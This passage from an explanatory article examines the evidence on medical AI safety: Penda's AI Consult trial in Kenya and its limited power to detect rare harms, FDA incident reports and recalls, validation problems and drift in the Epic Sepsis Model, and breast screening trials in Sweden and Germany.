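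More worryingly, clinicians often didn't stop bad advice. In the 2024 records that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out 42%. At that rate, about 175 of the 300 severe errors in the first section's example would reach patients despite full review, instead of 30. The tool also helped in those records, fully removing a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 visits. That is more than the 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes, but a count of visits doesn't measure how serious each risk was.

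Training can change how clinicians respond to alerts. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, 35–40% of all visits to officers with AI Consult ended with the problem behind a red alert uncorrected, about the same share as for officers who never saw the alerts. Penda then coached its staff and praised clinics that used the tool well, and the share fell to 20%. Most alerts were sound, so teaching officers to heed them should help patients overall, but it may also make officers more likely to accept the few dangerous ones. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore measure how often its reviewers stop bad advice as well as how often they take good advice.

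### What the trial could not see

The planners sized the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Deaths and hospitalisations were much rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group (0.3%) and 17 in the group without it (0.4%). The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but this time the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. That interval is compatible with anything from about 2,600 fewer serious events per million patients to about 3,400 more.

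For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of a trial needs roughly this many patients:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the event in the two arms. The difference between them is squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Change in deaths and hospitalisations | Patients per arm | Per arm, allowing for clustering |
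|---|---|---|
| Fall from 0.4% to 0.2% | 11,700 | 17,600 |
| Fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 |
| Rise from 0.4% to 0.5% | 70,000 | 105,000 |
| Rise from 0.40% to 0.41% | 6.3 million | 9.5 million |

The last row represents one additional serious event per 10,000 patients. By the rule of three, about 30,000 cases without a failure are enough to exclude a failure rate that low, provided people can recognise each failure as the AI's. A trial of this kind needs millions of patients because the additional deaths and admissions look like all the others and are hard to detect amid the chance variation in those others.

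The right-hand column allows for clustering. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so adding another of that clinician's patients provides less information than adding a patient of a new clinician. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The trial's planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which makes ρ about 0.0056.

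Penda has plenty of patients but would have too few clinicians. With that value of ρ, the patients of 103 clinicians could never provide more information than about 18,000 unrelated patients, however many people the clinicians saw. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.2% takes about 23,400 unrelated patients. Outcomes as rare as death may cluster less than treatment failures, which would ease this limit, but a trial of rare harms would still do better to add clinics than to run longer.

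An independent review judged that AI Consult had caused none of the serious events. Applying the rule of three to 4,693 patients gives an upper bound of about 640 AI-caused events per million, though clustering makes the true bound higher. The bound also depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise the AI's part in a death or an admission. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These 90 people outnumber all the patients known to have died or gone to hospital, though nothing suggests that they fared badly. The trial also excluded people who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom bad advice might have mattered most, and it followed the rest for only 14 days.

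Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm, and that finding no difference does not show that the two kinds of care are equally safe. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in serious events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial's backers decided not to extend it. The trial also tested only one version of the tool, which ran on a model released in May 2025. A larger trial would take longer, and the model it tests may be out of date before the trial ends.

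Some researchers collect better evidence on each case rather than studying more cases. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics using on-site physicians and laboratory tests. A laboratory test can expose a mistake that the clinician and the AI share, which a review of the notes alone could miss.

### Waiting for reports

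How many harmful events an organisation finds depends on how it looks for them. During the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports in 39,849 visits. In the trial, researchers who telephoned patients and checked records found 33 deaths and hospitalisations among 9,691 people, about 11 times the rate. The counts differ partly because staff report only suspected harm from care, and most hospital admissions don't result from mistakes in care. Even so, a safety system that relies on staff reports has much less information to work with.

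The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs such a system for medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Individual clinicians and patients can report them voluntarily, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains. The system covers every device on the market, so it can pick up events far too rare for any trial to detect.

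One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. Reuters found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong location for the instruments. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

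Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, and Reuters could not verify them.

Reports about TruDi rose about ninefold, from eight in three years (fewer than three a year) to 100 in about four years (25 a year). If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation did not change. The FDA's database does not record how often anyone uses a device, so the reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi but do not measure its risk. Willingness to report may also have changed. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which uses the same database to study a treatment without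 AI, lists both under-reporting and "stimulated reporting" among its weaknesses.

### Who or what caused the harm

Even a complete report may not show whether the AI was at fault. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Only two recorded a death, and according to both reports, the device was not responsible. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than the software.

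None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Without these details, investigators who pool reports to look for patterns cannot easily tell whether ten similar failures came from one hospital with a badly configured system or followed one software update.

Other AI errors never become incidents. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. An 80% forecast allows for one patient in five being healthy, so no single case looks like a malfunction. The fault appears only when someone compares all 100 forecasts with the outcomes. A clinician who finds a tool useless and stops looking at it also has no incident to report.

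A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found adverse event reports for only 36 of 691 devices. Some of the other 655 may be very safe and others hardly used. The rule of three cannot distinguish between them because nobody knows how many cases each one has handled. Hospitals may also have missed many events, as they missed half of the known harm to Medicare patients.

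### Recalls

In a recall, a company corrects or withdraws a product, so somebody has at least confirmed a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls across 60 of 950 AI devices, counting a recall once for every device it covered. Of these, 43% came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. Part of that difference may be because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But an analysis that allows for time on the market also shows the early peak, with 3.4% of devices having a recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

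Recalls of AI devices often have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked probe handle, low battery life and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, but also for software that flipped images and a product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnoses. In Lee and colleagues' count, 109 of the 182 recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors, the category where a faulty algorithm would most likely appear.

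Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports on 903 AI devices. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Neither source had any reports on 22 of the recalled devices, so incident reports gave little public sign of their problems.

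Testing before release seldom fills the gap. Among devices for which Lin and colleagues could find the size of the test, the median was 300 patients, enough at best to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Trials like Penda's are very rare for these products, as the title of a 2026 survey shows: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data, the conditions of its use and its performance. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming evidence. Under either proposal, the FDA would learn about faults that produce no incident report, but to compare the risks of two devices, it would also need to know how often people use each one. It would need staff to review this information. Five current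 and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with new AI devices after losing key people, and the health department said it was looking to increase capacity.

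## Sepsis alerts: one model in hundreds of hospitals

Incident reports and recalls reveal little about a model that ranks patients badly, because there is no obvious malfunction to report. Researchers have to compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. Several teams have done this for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Early treatment can save lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis as it develops.

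### How the model spread

Epic Systems sells software for electronic patient records. By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic released the sepsis model as part of this software in 2018, so existing customers did not need a separate product. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

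Every 20 minutes, the model uses data from the patient's record, including any antibiotics, to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. That sample is very large for medical AI, but its size cannot correct for a poor definition of the disease or show how the model will perform in hospitals unlike those in the three systems.

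### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. MedCity News (2021) misread the 0.63 as meaning that the model classified only 63% of patients correctly.

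The model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports, and it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Together, these figures imply roughly the following numbers of hospital stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 850 | 6,200 |
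| No alert | 1,700 | 29,700 |

Staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. They would have to examine 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within the next four hours. Wong told MedCity News that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

### Why it did worse than Epic reported

Part of the gap arises because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

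Epic's choice of starting point also made the task easier. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and often antibiotics. These orders enter the record and raise the model's score, which is later counted as a correct prediction even though the model has detected a suspicion the doctor already had. Researchers call this label leakage.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and evaluated the same model in three ways:

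| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

"Signs of treatment" here include blood cultures and lactate tests as well as antibiotics and fluids. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Among patients flagged using only scores from before such orders, 5% had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

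Leakage probably does not explain all of the last drop. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so more than half of its drop may reflect this added difficulty. The method may also have slightly understated the model's performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and patients whom doctors treated quickly had less time to reach a high one. Even so, an AUC of 0.47 provides no evidence that the model could warn doctors about a case they had not yet suspected.

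A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals also found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers think this is likely because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

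Other hospitals also got different numbers of alerts from the same threshold. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments that used Michigan's threshold, a score of 6. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits, compared with nearly a fifth of Michigan's hospital stays. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

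*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC ranges from 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests. Kamran and colleagues got results from 0.47 to 0.87 at a single hospital just by changing which scores they counted, so the published range doesn't show how much the model's performance varies between hospitals.

### Epic's reply and the second version

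Epic objected to the low alert threshold in the Michigan test and cited a study at another health system, Prisma Health. Epic said a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. It would indeed do so, but the model would then miss even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The AUC would stay the same because it covers every possible threshold. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

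Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each health system had tuned the model first. The old version ran silently so that the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version performed better at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

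The new version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order, depending on the site.

The sites still differed a great deal. For the table below, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row is calculated from their results.

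| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 10,000 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 800 | 500 |

A hospital cannot safely copy another's alert threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases and would have caught fewer at MetroHealth's threshold of 35. The hospital with the highest AUC also doesn't necessarily have the most trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity as before, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis.

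The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, in which case an alert would have added little.

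The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a correct alert counted as a false alarm if nobody treated the patient. Alerts could also have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that make a case count as sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

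### More patients, more alerts, the same staff

Across the four health systems, a threshold that catches 60% of cases would flag about 4,400 patients with sepsis and 17,200 without it, counting each patient once. If staff received every alert, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the number considerably but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

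The Michigan hospital saw about 270 patients a day during the study. At the 60% setting, the model would flag about 52 of them, seven of whom would have sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend almost nine hours a day on them. With twice as many patients, the model would flag 104. If staff still had time to check only 52, chosen at random, they would reach only half of the flagged patients with sepsis. The system as a whole would catch 30% of cases instead of 60%, although the model was just as accurate.

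The number of alerts can also grow without a fall in AUC. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the original model ranked patients about equally well among those with and without Covid-19, but produced very different numbers of alerts for the two groups. A hospital that monitors only the AUC could therefore miss a surge in its staff's workload.

There is less evidence on how staff respond to the alerts. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, write that poorly validated sepsis tools have caused alert fatigue, which makes clinicians slower to respond to patients who are deteriorating. This is plausible, and clinicians in Kenya ignored almost a quarter of the red alerts that physicians later reviewed. But the Michigan and four-system studies counted alerts without measuring how staff responded, so they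 cannot show how many sepsis alerts were ignored.

Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the original model. Staff may have ignored the alerts, or the alerts may have come after doctors had already decided on treatment. The hospital needs fewer false alarms or more people to respond if staff are ignoring useful alerts, and a better model if the alerts come too late.

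Kamran and colleagues also mention earlier research suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. The model's predictive value was no higher than 26% at any of the four sites when it was set to catch 60% of cases.

### Decline after installation

Wong and colleagues began collecting data as soon as each site installed the new version, and followed the sites for between two and about seventeen months. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for longer, 18 to 24 months. Kopanitsa does not name the products, but one predicts sepsis, one predicts general deterioration, one supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and one uses scans to predict bad outcomes. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study.

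| System | AUC before use | First 6 months | After 6 months | Calibration slope before use | First 6 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual frequencies, so that about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk go on to have the event. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. The sepsis system also came to overestimate risk in general. Its calibration intercept, which should be zero, fell to −0.41. As this is usually interpreted, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to a real risk of about 7%. A model that overestimates risk can still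 rank patients fairly well while putting too many of them over the alert threshold.

Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened as more of the expected data was missing or late when the model made its prediction. Changes in patients' age, sex and other characteristics were much more weakly associated with worse calibration. This suggests that calibration worsened mainly because of changes in how staff recorded care and how quickly data arrived. A hospital can monitor these changes without waiting to learn who became ill.

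The link between missing data and calibration is less well supported than the decline in calibration. Missing data increased in the same months that calibration fell, so the two trends may have coincided without one causing the other. Kopanitsa's main analysis adjusts for time, but four systems at one organisation provide little information for separating the possible causes.

Some of the apparent decline may reflect successful treatment. If a high score leads doctors to treat a patient early and prevent the predicted event, the patient counts as a false alarm. The more effectively doctors respond, the more the model appears to exaggerate risk, which is the direction of change Kopanitsa found. The paper acknowledges this problem but does not measure it. It also left out systems that their owners had frequently retrained or adjusted, so its results describe models without frequent updates.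 The consistent decline across four quite different systems still gives hospitals good reason to keep checking their models, although its size may differ elsewhere.

### How many hospitals check

Many hospitals have too few patients to detect a fall in sensitivity quickly. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. By the formula in the previous section, it needs about 385 sepsis cases before the change and as many after it. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, as in the four-system study, that means about 11,700 patients in each period. A hospital with 6,000 patients a year would need nearly two years of data for each period. Small hospitals would have to pool their results or rely on quicker signals, such as missing data and the number of alerts.

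US health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a national survey published in 2025. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of AI in hospitals and concluded that continuous monitoring after installation is underused. Hospitals can also be slow to act on tests done elsewhere. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original Epic model.

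## Breast screening: from test sets to national programmes

Breast screening has some of the best evidence for any medical AI, because researchers in Sweden and Germany have compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading in more than half a million women. Such evidence is hard to gather because nearly everyone screened is healthy and a missed cancer may take two years to become apparent, whereas a hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis.

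A screening programme invites women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. They can refer a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, and the programme recalls the woman for further tests if suspicion remains. Screening detects cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images.

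### Test sets with too many cancers

A random sample of 500 mammograms would contain about three cancers, too few to measure what share of cancers a radiologist or a program finds. Researchers therefore often use an enriched test set, which contains a much higher share of cancers than real screening does.

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney and colleagues (2020) tested a Google system on an enriched US dataset and a representative UK one. The UK set covered 25,856 women, according to Interventional News' *AI system outperforms expert radiologists in detecting breast cancer*. HealthDay's *AI system outperforms radiologists in breast cancer prediction* (2020) reports that the AI reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points on the US set but only 1.2 on the UK set. It reduced false negatives by 9.4 points on the US set and 2.7 on the UK set.

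Among a million women, the US reduction of 5.7 points would mean about 57,000 fewer false alarms, and the British reduction of 1.2 points about 12,000. Differences in how the two countries screen may explain some of the gap. But a health service that had only the US figure would have expected nearly five times the benefit that the British figure implies.

Enriched sets are a poor guide to real screening for three reasons. Predictive value falls with prevalence, as the first section explained. The sets also contain too few healthy women to measure specificity precisely. If half of 500 scans show cancer, a measured specificity of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, or 27,000 women per million. Swedish radiologists recall only about 19,000 women per million, so a test on such a set could miss a doubling of recalls. Radiologists may also read differently when they expect to see many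 cancers.

In any test on stored images, enriched or not, researchers may also count a correct AI warning as a false alarm. This can happen when the AI flags a scan that the original radiologists cleared, because nobody examined the woman further at the time.

*Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), published in the *BMJ*, reviewed the early evidence. It included 12 studies with a total of 131,822 women, according to Physician's Weekly (2021). Three retrospective studies of 79,910 women tested 36 AI systems. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists together.

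In those three studies, 2.4% of the women had cancer, roughly two to four times the share in the ordinary screening populations that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes. According to Medical Xpress' *Insufficient evidence that AI breast cancer screening is accurate enough* (2021), the reviewers concluded that the evidence was "a long way from having the quality and quantity required" for clinical use. They asked for randomised trials and large studies of commercial systems working alongside radiologists.

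### How AI and radiologists share the reading

The effect of an AI system depends on which decisions it influences. Programmes have tried three main arrangements, and each leaves different errors for a person to catch:

| Use of AI | If the AI misses a cancer | If a radiologist misses a cancer | If the AI raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage: AI decides whether one or two radiologists read the scan | One radiologist still reads it | The AI's marks may reveal it, and a second radiologist reads the scan if its score is high | Radiologists decide whether to recall |
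| Second reader: AI replaces one of the two radiologists | The other radiologist can still refer it | The AI can refer it to a consensus meeting | Radiologists at the meeting can dismiss it |
| Warning: AI objects when a radiologist clears a suspicious scan | Two radiologists still read it | The warning prompts another look | The radiologist can reject the warning |

None of these arrangements lets the AI clear a woman by itself. But the first two remove a human reader from most scans, so there is no second radiologist to catch a cancer that the AI and the remaining radiologist both miss.

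A second reader, human or artificial, helps less than it would if readers missed cancers independently. If two independent readers each missed 30% of cancers, together they would miss only 9%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data showing that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Some cancers are hard for any reader to see, and others are not yet present at the time of screening.

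The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested the second-reader arrangement on 55,581 women. AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. Adding the AI as a third reader also worked better than ordinary double reading, but it does not reduce the number of scans radiologists must read.

### The Swedish randomised trial

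*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial tested triage by AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

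Radiologists could see the score before they began reading a scan. The designers intended it to make them worry less about harmless findings on low-risk scans and look harder at high-risk ones. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to reveal the marks only after reading the scan without them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
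| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings. The AI group had 83 more recalls, but only seven more false alarms.

Radiologists were instructed to recall women whose scans the AI ranked in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Recalling all of them automatically would have added 400 recalls, more than half the total number of false alarms in the AI group.

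An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had been less clear. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those rates imply that AI-supported reading found about 1.2 times as many cancers among the first 80,000 women and about 1.6 times as many among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI, but chance could also produce a change of this size.

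The average may also hide a weakness in detecting invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but a national programme would have enough cases to check.

Software failure is another small problem that grows with volume. The system failed to analyse 342 scans in the AI group, so radiologists read them in the ordinary way. At that rate, a programme would have about 6,400 such scans per million women and would need radiologists available to read them.

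### Cancers that appear after a clear scan

Detection figures are a poor measure of missed disease, because doctors do not investigate women whose scans look normal. Researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled round. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Bloomberg that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a stand-in for deaths, which take much longer to count.

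Counting interval cancers is slow too. MASAI's researchers followed every woman for at least two years and allowed another six months for diagnoses to reach the cancer registry. The results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. Interval cancers are also rare, with only 175 among about 106,000 women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

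The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and it narrowly succeeded. It did not show that AI reduces them. Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", and Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had been shown for the first time to improve patients' outcomes. A difference of 11 cancers is too small to support either claim. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but they too could be due to chance.

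A trial would need about 580,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, according to the sample-size formula in the Kenya section. MASAI provides firmer evidence that radiologists did 44% less reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. The other tumours may have been hidden by dense tissue or have grown after the scan. If the same share applied in Sweden, about 550 of the 1,760 interval cancers per million women would have been visible to radiologists at screening.

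AI may notice some signs that people cannot, but progress on interval cancers is uneven. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the older one, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0%. A test set of only cancers that radiologists had already found would have shown a clear improvement, but on the cancers for which improvement matters least.

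### Germany: radiologists chose when to use AI

A German study called PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of them read it in a viewer made by Vara, a company that employed some of the paper's authors.

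The viewer tagged more than half of scans as normal. It also had a "safety net", a warning that appeared when a radiologist cleared a scan the AI had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this warning on 2,233 scans and changed their minds on 1,077. Doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers among these women. The paper says these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some.

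Radiologists could choose a viewer for each scan, and many could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, which was quick, and switched to another program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for difficult cases. This put more healthy women in the AI group and made AI look worse at finding cancer.

The researchers learned of the habit during the study and changed their analysis. For each scan, they estimated the chance that it would be read with AI, given the team of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They weighted each scan by its estimated chance of being in the other group. If a team reads 90 of 100 normal-tagged scans with AI, each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other ten gets 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of nine. This let the researchers compare scans of the same kind read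 by the same team, and it gave little influence to teams that almost always or almost never used AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), more than double the unweighted difference. The recall rate with AI went from higher than the rate without AI to slightly lower. This change probably comes from differences between teams, since correcting for the "normal" tags alone would have raised the AI group's recall rate.

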